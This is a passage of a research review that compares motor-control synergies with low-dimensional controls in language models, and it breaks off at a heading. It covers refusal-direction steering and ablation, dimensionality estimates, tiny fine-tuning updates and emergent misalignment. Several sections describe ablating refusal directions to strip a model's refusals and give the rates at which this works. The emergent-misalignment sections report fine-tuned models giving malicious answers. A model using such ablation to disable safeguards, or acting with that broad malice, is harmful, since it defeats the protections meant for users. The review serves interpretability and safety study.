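Attempts to list everything that a model represents also challenge the synergy picture. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem that motivates these attempts, which is that a model has to represent far more concepts than its activations have coordinates. The concepts therefore cannot all have directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, they share the space by using overlapping directions, which works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

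Two coordinates can hold three features in this way. Suppose the features have directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are equally spaced around a circle. If the activation is (2, 0), the amount along the first direction is 2 and the amount along each of the others is −1. A reader who treats negative amounts as zero will correctly conclude that only the first feature is active. If all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel out, so the activation is (0, 0) and the reader detects none of them.

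A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to recover such features. It rewrites each activation as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a non-negative amount, and nearly all of these amounts are zero. The formula is the same as the synergy model's, with a dictionary of features in place of the table of synergies. But the synergy table has fewer columns than there are muscles, while the dictionary has many more columns than the activation has coordinates.

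If a researcher can turn each feature up or down, a model has thousands of controls, and each task uses a small number of them. Bizzi and Cheung conceded that muscle synergies might be similar, with any one task looking low-dimensional but the full repertoire not. The dictionary of features is therefore a serious alternative to the idea that a few directions control behaviour in general.

However, the number of features is weak evidence for the number of controls. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training it, so a larger count may partly reflect that choice. A feature can also represent something, such as a prompt's topic, without being useful for changing what the model does. Pham and colleagues note growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often perform worse than simpler linear methods. If the features were the model's real controls, using them should give an advantage.

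### Many directions with one effect

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that a model can have many refusal directions but only one control over whether it refuses. They extracted 11 directions from different kinds of prompt, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

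They then tested each direction on 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. They chose the prompts so that each model initially refused half of each group. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column, from a separate test, gives the share of refusals that ablating the direction removed.

| Source of the direction | Refusals of prompts it should refuse, after adding | Refusals of harmless prompts, after adding | Refusals removed by ablating |
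|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 88% | 85% | 19.5% |
| Incomplete questions | 65% | 70% | 17.6% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 92% | 90% | 14.5% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | 19.1% |
| General safety | 99% | 100% | 14.1% |
| All 11 kinds mixed | – | – | 69.5% |

Adding almost any of the directions made the model refuse more prompts of every kind, and none helped it distinguish the prompts it should refuse from those it should answer. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control knob. Their effects look similar partly because of a ceiling effect, since a model that refuses nearly every prompt leaves no room for the directions to differ. But the team saw the same trade-off with weaker steering, although some of the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

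Ablation separates the directions more clearly. No single category's direction removed more than 40 per cent of Llama's refusals, while one direction extracted from a mixture of all 11 categories removed about 70 per cent. The mixed direction removed 81 per cent in Gemma and 87 per cent in a Qwen model. This is good evidence for a shared component that each category's direction captures only in part. However, Joad and colleagues also write that ablating the general safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse. That is hard to reconcile with this test, where ablating it removed 2 to 14 per cent of refusals across the three models.

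Using sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama, the team found a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds, which seem to affect the style of a refusal. Adding the direction from questions that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it is not human, while adding the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that directions for missing knowledge and for safety both generally increased refusals but led models to give different reasons.

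There is also a mathematical reason to expect many directions to have the same effect. A four-jointed arm can move its joints in some ways without moving its pointer, and an activation can change in some ways without changing the output. Adding any such change to a working steering direction gives another that works equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that infinitely many directions can have equivalent effects, so a direction's effect does not show what the model represents internally.

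Even directions at right angles can act through the same control. Suppose refusal depends only on the first of two coordinates. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles, but adding either with strength 2 raises the first coordinate by 1.42. Every non-negative combination of them raises it too, so these combinations form a two-dimensional cone even though only one coordinate controls refusal.

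Ablation is a stricter test in this example. If the activation is (2, 0), ablating the first direction leaves (1, −1), which only halves the first coordinate, the one that controls refusal. The directions in the cones of Wollschläger and colleagues had to work under ablation as well as addition, so this objection does not rule them out. But if refusal required a first coordinate of at least 1.5, halving it would be enough to prevent refusal. Ablating the second direction as well would bring the coordinate to zero, so ablation could work better with each added direction even if there were only one control. Ablating the independent directions reduced refusal while leaving the averaged direction's presence almost unchanged, so the averaged direction is not the only control. However, the independent directions could still all overlap with one control that nobody has isolated.

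### Telling many directions from many controls

Researchers have to measure several outcomes to find more than one control over a model's output. An experiment that records only whether the model refuses cannot tell two controls apart, just as measuring only the height of a hand cannot show that it also moves sideways. Suppose that adding one direction raises the refusal rate by 60 percentage points and leaves judgements of harm unchanged, while adding another raises refusals by 60 points and judgements of harm by 50. Changing the strength of the first direction cannot reproduce the effect of the second, so there are at least two controls.

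The harmfulness and refusal directions pass this test in the experiments so far. The 11 directions of Joad and colleagues pass it only if the style of a refusal or the reasons given for it count as outcomes. A model may therefore have one main control over whether it refuses and several over how it refuses.

Researchers could also test whether the 11 directions share a route inside the model by adding each one at an early layer and ablating the mixed direction at later layers. If an added direction no longer caused refusals, it would be acting through the mixed direction; if it still did, it would have a route of its own. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes a more detailed method, which traces the connections through which a refusal steering vector affects the output. Two directions that look different but act through the same connections would count as one control. The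 directions might only partly share a route, because ablating the mixed direction left between 13 and 31 per cent of refusals in place.

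## The case that measurement and training create the low dimension

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas found synergy-like patterns in cadaver arms, which no nervous system controlled. Low dimension in a language model could likewise come from measurement or training rather than from a control strategy. Researchers' methods might return only a few directions regardless of what the model was doing, in which case better methods would find more. Or the training data might be so repetitive that a few directions were enough. The control would then be real, but different training would have spread it over more directions.

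### Averages that always give one direction

Subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful prompts gives a single refusal direction, even if every harmful prompt moves the activations differently. Labunets also subtracts the harmless average from the activation for each harmful prompt separately, and the refusal direction is the average of these differences. Suppose two prompts have differences of (4, 3) and (4, −3). The second coordinates cancel, so the refusal direction is (4, 0). Ablating it would leave (0, 3) and (0, −3).

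Even two random halves of the same set of prompts would yield a direction, because their averages never match exactly. So a direction means little until researchers test it on new prompts and compare it with random directions.

The choice of prompts also affects how many directions a study finds. Joad and colleagues estimated each of their 11 directions from just 32 prompts that the model should refuse and 32 harmless ones. Most of the directions shared one pool of harmless prompts, so they differed mainly because of the prompts to be refused. A team that had collected only one type of prompt to be refused would have found only one of the directions.

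Researchers also calculate candidate directions at many layers and token positions, then keep the one whose ablation reduces refusal most. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) measures refusal by the probability that an answer opens with a word typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" in English. This measure favours directions that control the opening word, but whether the model refuses may be determined elsewhere in the model.

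### Counts that change with the data

The number of directions that principal component analysis finds depends on how much of the variance they are required to explain. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports that two components held 90 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's 768-coordinate activations after an early layer. Reaching about 95 per cent took eight components, 99 per cent took 64, and 99.9 per cent took 256.

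The measured number of dimensions also depends on which tokens the researcher includes. Language models produce "massive activations", enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These values can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that because of them, a single component held 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token cut that component's share from 97 per cent to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B. The Llama activations can therefore look one-dimensional or high-dimensional depending on whether the analysis includes the first token of each text. Subtracting averages avoids part of this problem, since any value that is the same for every prompt cancels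 out.

Small samples also make the count too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied this bias in the participation ratio, a measure of dimension that needs no threshold:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one principal component. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2.

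The bias arises because the standard calculation in effect compares every prompt's activation with every other's, and also with itself. When activations vary in many dimensions, those for two different prompts usually have little in common, but each is perfectly similar to itself. With 50 prompts, one comparison in 50 is a self-comparison, which makes the activations look more alike than they are. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for large samples in which no prompt or neuron dominates:

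1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

P is the number of prompts or other stimuli, and Q is the number of recorded neurons. The Q term matters in brain research because electrodes reach only a few of the neurons. The made-up example below omits it because researchers can read every coordinate of a language model's activations.

| Number of prompts | Measured dimension if the true one is 100 | Measured dimension if the true one is 1,000 |
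|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 48 |
| 500 | 83 | 333 |
| 5,000 | 98 | 833 |

With 50 prompts, a tenfold difference in the true dimension almost disappears.

The team's corrected estimator leaves out comparisons of a prompt or a neuron with itself. On simulated data with 50 true dimensions and added noise, its estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. It was also the least sensitive to sample size in recordings from the brains of mice, monkeys and people. The team then tested it on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the standard method greatly underestimated the dimension, although its estimates still rose towards the middle layers and then fell.

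The correction assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the ones the researcher cares about, so it cannot make up for a narrow choice of prompts.

Sample size probably does not explain the low counts for personas. The participation ratio is typically close to the number of components that explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance, so it is roughly comparable with the counts Lu and colleagues reported at 70 per cent. Their highest count was 19 components, from 377 role vectors, and the rule above would raise it only to about 20. Their choice of roles and their averaging over many answers could have had a larger effect.

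### Variance is a poor guide to importance

As the two-finger example showed, a component with little variance can still matter. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to detect a simple feature and a complex feature of its input. It detected both perfectly in new examples, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance and the complex one for only about 5 per cent. A researcher who kept the top few components would have missed half of what the network did. The gap arose partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and it narrowed when the researchers trained the complex feature first. They report similar biases in transformers.

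Salfati tested the same point in GPT-2 by keeping only the highest-variance components in its middle layers. The table gives the resulting perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Components kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
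| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Even the last 0.1 per cent of the variance made a large difference, and massive activations may be the main reason. Delisle and Tan found that one component accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer, so most of the variance that Salfati kept may have had little to do with the content of the text.

These outliers also distort the evidence for many directions, since poor measurement can produce spurious controls as well as hide real ones. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance overall but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component. In GPT-2, they ranked the features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 did not reappear when they trained another autoencoder from a different random start. When they set the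 first component aside before training, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top features in the affected models reappeared.

Intervention can show whether a set of components matters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examined how a model tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The researchers averaged the activations for each character count and took the principal components of those averages. Ablating the resulting subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They compared this with ablating a random subspace of the same size. Changing the activations within six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. The researchers warn that such a subspace may also carry unrelated features.

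### How identical openings concentrate refusal training

Labunets proposes that refusal looks low-dimensional because many refusals in training data open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Safety training commonly pairs harmful prompts with these written refusals. The study focuses on the first token of the answer in OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, 16 layers and 2,048 coordinates per activation.

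At that point, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability p. Its output layer also has a vector w for each token, and a token becomes more probable as the final activation moves along its vector. If the refusal in the training data opens with token r, a training step on the activation would push it along

w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

Training pushes towards w_r, the vector of the required opening token, and away from an average of the token vectors weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. When every refusal opens with "I", w_r is the same for every prompt. The average can differ between prompts, but not by much if the model predicts similar openings.

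For example, suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "I", (0, 1) for "Sorry" and (−1, −1) for "Sure", and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 1 as the first word of its answer. A refusal that opens with "I" pushes the activation by (2, 1), and one that opens with "Sorry" pushes it by (1, 2). A hundred refusals that open with "I" all push it in the same direction, while a mix of the two openings pushes it in two directions. These directions are still similar, because both lead away from "Sure".

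Labunets uses stable rank to measure how concentrated the training targets are. Stable rank is the total squared size of a matrix divided by its squared size along its strongest direction. The matrix here has a row for each refusal and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the token that opens the refusal and zeros elsewhere.

With N refusals, the total squared size is N, because each row adds 1. No refusal has two opening tokens, so the columns do not overlap, and the strongest direction is simply the column for the most common opening. Its squared size is the number of refusals that use that opening. This gives the lemma:

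stable rank = N / (number of refusals with the most common opening) = 1 / (largest share)

| Openings in the training refusals | Largest share | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 1 |
| Four, in equal shares | 25% | 4 |
| Four, with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10% | 70% | about 1.4 |

Adding a few rare alternatives to a standard opening therefore has little effect on the measured dimension. The bottom row again shows that the count depends on the measure, since the same data have four openings, a participation ratio of 1.9 and a stable rank of 1.4.

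The lemma describes the training targets, but a model's activations need not follow them, because training changes the weights and so affects the activations only indirectly. Labunets therefore took one very small training step for each of 60 prompts, recorded how the activations moved, and restored the weights. In a middle layer, steps towards refusals moved the activations along the existing refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The main axis of movement had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The movements had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, as did the harmful prompts' differences from the harmless average.

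However, the movements and the differences overlapped only partly beyond the average direction. In the middle layer, the overlap depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the step was towards a refusal.

The timing is also consistent with training creating the low dimension. OLMo's developers published versions of the model from several stages of training. The base model rarely refused and had no refusal direction that Labunets could usefully ablate. Such a direction appeared after the developers fine-tuned the model on written answers. Later stages kept nearly the same direction, but ablating it removed more refusals. The stages differ in their data and methods, so the comparison cannot show which change was responsible.

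### The effect of varied openings

Labunets first varied the openings of refusals without retraining the model, using 80 harmful prompts that the model had refused with answers beginning with "I". Labunets paired each prompt with a substitute refusal from a pool with between one and 16 different openings, then calculated how training on that refusal would push the activations. The stable rank of these pushes rose with the number of openings. In the last layer it soon levelled off, because the model's predictions stayed the same. In the middle layer it was, on average, 2.3 times as high as in the last.

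A second test used different sets of 80 harmful prompts, chosen so that the refusals in each set had between one and 16 openings. In sets with more openings, the harmful prompts' differences from the harmless average had a higher stable rank. Ablating the refusal direction in those sets increased harmful answers less and reduced refusals slightly less. But the prompts differed between sets, so something else about them could have caused the effect.

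The fine-tuning experiment is more convincing because it kept the prompts the same. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings in equal shares. Labunets trained each copy until it refused at least 60 per cent of the questions, then ablated its refusal direction. Copies trained with more varied openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals. A second AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal, so the result does not depend on a list of typical opening words.

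Labunets also followed two of the copies through training. In both, ablation worked best when the refusal rate first reached its maximum and became less effective with further training. At its most effective, it lowered the number of refusals on 40 questions by 22 (55 percentage points) in the copy with eight openings and by 15 (37.5 points) in the copy with 16. The effect of ablation therefore depends on the length of training as well as the variety of openings.

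The results support the proposed mechanism, but only in one small model, in English and with few prompts. Labunets calculated each refusal direction from the same prompts used to test it, so the direction may work less well on other prompts. The attack removed only one direction, and an attack on several might have eliminated the difference between the copies. Stable rank does not measure how strongly a direction affects behaviour. The model already refused harmful requests before the chemistry training, so the experiment added to an existing refusal mechanism. Starting from the base model would be a cleaner test of how that mechanism forms.

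### Structure that refusal training does not explain

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that the refusal direction can be present before safety training, so the training does not always create it. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48 per cent of them on average, compared with 90 per cent for the chat versions. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, steering with the refusal direction made the base models refuse more, and ablating it almost eliminated their refusals. The Assistant Axis also appears to originate at least partly in the base model.

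But a base model may already have seen refusals like those used in safety training. Both of these models were trained after ChatGPT's release, so their pretraining text could have included its answers. Kissane and colleagues therefore also tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT. It too refused about half the requests, but often by replying that it did not understand or could not help. Ablation did not work on it. LLaMA 1 7B is also less capable than newer models, which could explain the difference.

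Readers of the study pointed out that the developers of Qwen 2 mixed examples of following instructions into its pretraining data, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Developers can also teach safety deliberately during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) did so, and the success rate of attacks on its base models fell from 9.9 per cent to between 1.0 and 2.9 per cent before any fine-tuning.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared refusal directions from three stages of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on written answers, and the finished chat model. The table shows what each direction did in the finished model.

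| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned on written answers | 36% | 98% |
| Finished model | 1% | 100% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, so fine-tuning must have done more than strengthen it. Du and colleagues also found limited transfer from base to chat in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the two models in which Kissane and colleagues had transferred a direction from chat to base. Some refusal mechanism can evidently exist before safety training, but that training does much to shape the direction that controls refusal in the finished model.

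Truthfulness is a better counterexample. Du and colleagues also extracted a direction that separates true statements from false ones. When applied to the finished model, the base model's version of this direction switched answers between "true" and "false" about as well as the finished model's own version did. Repetitive refusals cannot have created this direction, so they are not the only source of low-dimensional control. However, the task had only two possible answers, which makes a single direction likely, and pretraining data could still have shaped that direction.

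Similar results in many models are less likely to be accidents. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 chat models they tested. Joad and colleagues found the same pattern of many directions with one main effect in three models with different vocabularies and training data, and they attribute it to the structure of safety-trained models in general. But similarities in the training data could also explain these results. If most developers train on refusals that begin in similar ways, Labunets's mechanism would produce a similar result in all their models, much as similar skeletons could produce similar synergies in different people.

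Refusals open with different words in different languages, yet *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that the same refusal direction works across them, which shared opening words cannot fully explain. A model might still learn the direction mostly from English refusals and then use it for requests with the same meaning in other languages.

Tests on new prompts best address the worry that measurement creates the low dimension. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) calculated a direction for one type of response from 50 prompts and tested it on another 50, then swapped the two sets. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in one test and 44 in the other, but preserved the behaviour. A direction that merely reflected chance differences between prompts would be unlikely to pass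 these tests, but one that came from repetitive training could pass them easily, because the training would also have changed the model's responses to new prompts.

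## What fine-tuning shows about the number of controls

If a few controls govern a model's behaviour, a very small change to its weights should be enough to alter that behaviour. Experiments have found that tiny changes are enough, but this can also happen because a task has many solutions and training can reach one by almost any route. The evidence is more informative when separate rounds of training on different material end up changing the same thing.

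### Intrinsic dimension

To find the smallest change that works, researchers restrict what training can alter:

(new weights) = (old weights) + P z

Training adjusts only z, a short list of numbers, which a fixed map P turns into changes to the full set of weights. P corresponds to the table of synergies and z to the commands, except that here the researcher chooses the table. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length of the shortest z that reaches a chosen score, often 90 per cent of what the model achieves when training can change every weight. Any one choice of P gives only an upper limit on how many numbers the task needs, because a different map might need fewer.

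A system with many controls can have a low intrinsic dimension. Suppose ten fingers must press with a total force of 10 newtons and currently produce 7. Let P raise the first finger's force by 1 newton and the second's by 0.5 newtons for each unit of a single number z. Setting z to 2 adds the missing 3 newtons. Almost any other P would also work, unless its changes cancelled out. One number is enough because the task sets one condition and leaves the other nine degrees of freedom in the uncontrolled manifold. It would be enough whether the nervous system normally moved the fingers separately or in groups. Intrinsic dimension is therefore closer to a count of the conditions a task sets than to a count of controls.

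The number of controls also depends heavily on the training material. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, varying only the style of the example solutions. For each style, they tried low-rank updates of increasing size until the model reached 63 per cent accuracy on the training problems.

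| Style of the example solutions | Trained numbers needed |
|---|---|
| A short program that a computer runs | 1.5 million |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 2.1 million |
| One or two sentences of reasoning | 3.9 million |
| One or two sentences, plus two irrelevant steps | 533 million |
| One or two sentences, with half the solutions wrong | 2.7 billion |
| The answer alone | 5.2 billion |

The rows differ in how consistent a rule the examples followed and how close that rule was to something the model could already do, but the model had the same controls throughout. Styles that needed fewer numbers also led to better results on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across 14 styles. But reasoning did not always help. On a group of puzzles that included counting rectangles and rotating coloured cubes, examples that gave only the answer needed the fewest numbers, about 400,000.

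### Learning with 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got by with far fewer. Even a low-rank update with a single pattern per matrix usually contains millions of numbers, so they designed a smaller one, called TinyLoRA. For each weight matrix W, the update is

new W = old W + U S (z₁R₁ + z₂R₂ + …) Vᵀ

V holds the two input patterns to which the matrix responds most strongly, U holds the two matching output patterns, and S holds the strength of each response. All three come from the original matrix and stay fixed. Each R is a fixed, random two-by-two table that reconnects the two inputs to the two outputs. Training adjusts only the z's, which many matrices can share.

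The team trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. They compared this with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions.

| Trained numbers | Score after reinforcement learning | Score after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
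| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain because the paper gives the model's starting score as 76 per cent in the text but 88.2 per cent in a results table, which takes that figure from an earlier study. If the higher score is correct, training 13 numbers would add less than four percentage points.

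The result is clearer on harder tests. After training on more difficult problems, the model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent when 13 numbers were trained, and to 53.2 per cent with 196. Training all 7.6 billion weights gave 55.2 per cent. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full training, although the figures for no training and full training again come from the earlier study.

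Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs fewer trained values than supervised training because it gives the model less information to learn. If the model attempts a problem four times and each attempt is marked right or wrong, it receives at most four yes-or-no facts about the problem. A written solution also contains choices of wording, order and layout, and supervised training makes the model reproduce all of them without showing which ones matter. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly. But the same model needed very different numbers of trained values for the same task, depending only on how the team taught it, which is a reason not to treat that number as a count of controls.

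Training only 13 numbers could also change a model's activations in more than 13 directions. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers with seven adjustable matrices in each, and all 196 matrices share the 13 numbers. Each altered matrix can change its output along two directions of its own, so the whole update could affect the activations in as many as 392 directions.

### Selecting an ability and carrying it out

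A tiny update to a model may select an ability that the model already has, even though the ability itself relies on millions of weights. Similarly, a teacher may raise pupils' marks with the three words "show your working", but describing what the pupils know about arithmetic would take far more words.

Morris and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, suggesting that the model already stores the knowledge it needs and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Several of their results fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come within 5 per cent of their best performance, as expected if they had more abilities to select from. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models and hardly improved with fewer than five. Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems, in which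 case a smaller update would have been enough.

Researchers could test the explanation by giving the model many attempts at each problem before fine-tuning it. If at least one attempt succeeded on nearly every problem that the fine-tuned model solves, the update would mostly have made existing solutions more likely. If every attempt failed on some of those problems, the update must have helped to build something new.

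For the synergy hypothesis, a selector still counts as a control. The result would then support a small number of controls over how a model approaches a problem, but it would not show how many dimensions the reasoning takes. The evidence so far all concerns mathematics, so it is unclear whether changing a handful of numbers could make a model better at, say, writing fiction.

### Directions shared by hundreds of models

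Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that separate training runs change a model in overlapping ways. If almost any small change would do, the runs could have succeeded by changing unrelated things. The researchers collected 500 low-rank updates for one language model, Mistral 7B, each trained on a different task. For every layer, they pooled the updates, subtracted the average and looked for principal components. Most of the information lay in 16 or fewer directions per layer.

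They then set aside nine tasks, computed the shared directions from the others, and rebuilt the updates for the nine using only those directions. The score below measures how closely the model's answers matched reference answers.

| Updates used to find the shared directions | Score on the nine tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original updates, not rebuilt | 73.7 |

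When the shared directions were learned from enough updates, updates rebuilt from them performed almost as well as the originals, even on tasks not used to choose the directions. In a separate comparison, updates rebuilt from the leftover directions performed far worse, so the evidence for the shared directions goes beyond the variance they explain.

Sixteen shared directions per layer still allow far more than 16 controls. Each of these updates consists of two factors per matrix, and each factor contains 16 patterns. Describing a factor's 16 patterns in terms of the 16 shared directions takes 256 numbers, and every matrix in every layer needs its own set. The updates can therefore change the model in very different ways even though they use the same directions.

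The 500 updates may also share a common vocabulary because the same team trained them all from the same base model with the same method. A shared base model might make updates look alike, much as a shared skeleton can make muscle patterns look alike. Another difficulty, which Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge, is that different pairs of factors can multiply to give exactly the same update. They analyzed the factors that training happened to produce, so an analysis of the full updates might give different results.

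Models trained from scratch would answer the objection about origins, but the best evidence from such models comes from image networks. Nine of these networks, trained on different pictures from random starting weights, shared directions that preserved most of their accuracy. Those directions described small filters, typically three pixels by three, and patterns among only nine numbers cannot differ much. There is less evidence from whole language models. The reported results for 50 versions of Llama 3 8B include how quickly the variance falls off across components but not how well rebuilt models perform, and the table above suggests that 50 may be too few to find the shared directions reliably. The collection of 177 GPT-2 models includes dozens from a single project.

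The paper's mathematical argument shows when researchers could accurately estimate a shared subspace if one exists, but evidence that it exists has to come from the experiments. Nobody has worked out what the individual directions mean, so researchers cannot yet match them with behaviours such as refusing or flattering.

### Emergent misalignment

Behaviour is a more direct test of convergence. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, in which narrow harmful training makes a model broadly misaligned, is called emergent misalignment.

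Insecure code is one of several kinds of training data that can cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user wanted ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Wrong advice in every field had this broad effect, unlike correct advice. Subtle errors misaligned the model slightly more than obvious ones.

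Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. The training included no examples of malice or bad advice, and the only feedback was a score. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Their reasoning matches the explanation for learning with 13 numbers, since in both cases a very sparse signal was enough to bring out complex behavior.

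### One direction reached from different starting points

Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest fine-tuning that would cause emergent misalignment. They used rank-1 adapters, which are low-rank updates with a single pattern. Each adapter adds a fixed direction to the activation, in proportion to how much of its input lies along another fixed direction. This resembles steering, except that the strength depends on the input. Nine of these adapters, trained on bad medical advice, were enough to misalign a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, and even one adapter on one matrix had some effect.

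To find out what the training had changed, Soligo, Turner and colleagues averaged the activations for misaligned answers and subtracted the average for aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the original chat model's activations made as many as half of its answers misaligned. In the model with nine adapters, ablating the direction cut misaligned answers from about 11 per cent to 1 per cent.

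The same direction also worked in a model fine-tuned very differently, with 336 adapters and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Ablating it there reduced misaligned answers from 20.2 to 4.5 per cent. Medicine and sport share little vocabulary, and the second fine-tuning could have changed the model in many more ways. Both still relied on largely the same direction, which is some of the best evidence in this area for a shared control.

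However, when the team trained a single adapter, its output direction b had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the shared misalignment direction at the same layer. The two directions are therefore almost at right angles, even though both cause misalignment. Two random directions in a model of this size would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in magnitude.

Part of the explanation is that b contains a little of the shared direction. Removing that part from b lowered misalignment by 30 per cent, while removing the shared direction from the activations at the same layer lowered it by 76 per cent. The effects of the two directions also become more alike as they pass through the model. When the team steered with each direction separately, the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine similarity of 0.42. Two nearly unrelated directions can thus have partly the same effect,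 just as two refusal directions at right angles could both act through one control. Counting controls by comparing the adapters' directions would therefore give too high a number.

Of the nine adapters, two seemed to specialise in bad medical advice and six in general misalignment. Fine-tuning therefore taught them something specific to medical advice as well, and the shared direction accounts for only the general misalignment.

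### Why training finds the general solution

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle fit its training examples by learning to give bad advice only about medicine. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 paper from the same line of work, reports that models can learn this narrow solution but tend not to. The researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities from their original values to obtain it.

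The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, achieving a lower loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and more stable when disturbed. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text. Experts in a preregistered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment, so it was not obvious from the training data that training would favor the general solution.

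A rank-1 adapter shows why the narrow solution might be harder to learn. For the model to misbehave only on medical questions, the adapter needs a direction a that responds only to medicine. But all the training examples are medical, so an adapter that always responds does equally well on them, and only the penalty favors the selective one.

This preference closely resembles the result of the virtual surgeries, where people adapted faster when their existing synergies could solve the task. Fine-tuning also seems to produce the solution that uses what is already in the model. However, the surgeries compared two tasks with one kind of solution each, while the misalignment experiment compared two solutions to a single task. Old synergies also slowed people down when they could not solve the task, whereas the model succeeded at its task but changed its behaviour in many other situations too.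 The misalignment experiment comes close to the fourth test from motor research, which would also compare how much training each solution takes when updates can change all the weights.

### Persona features

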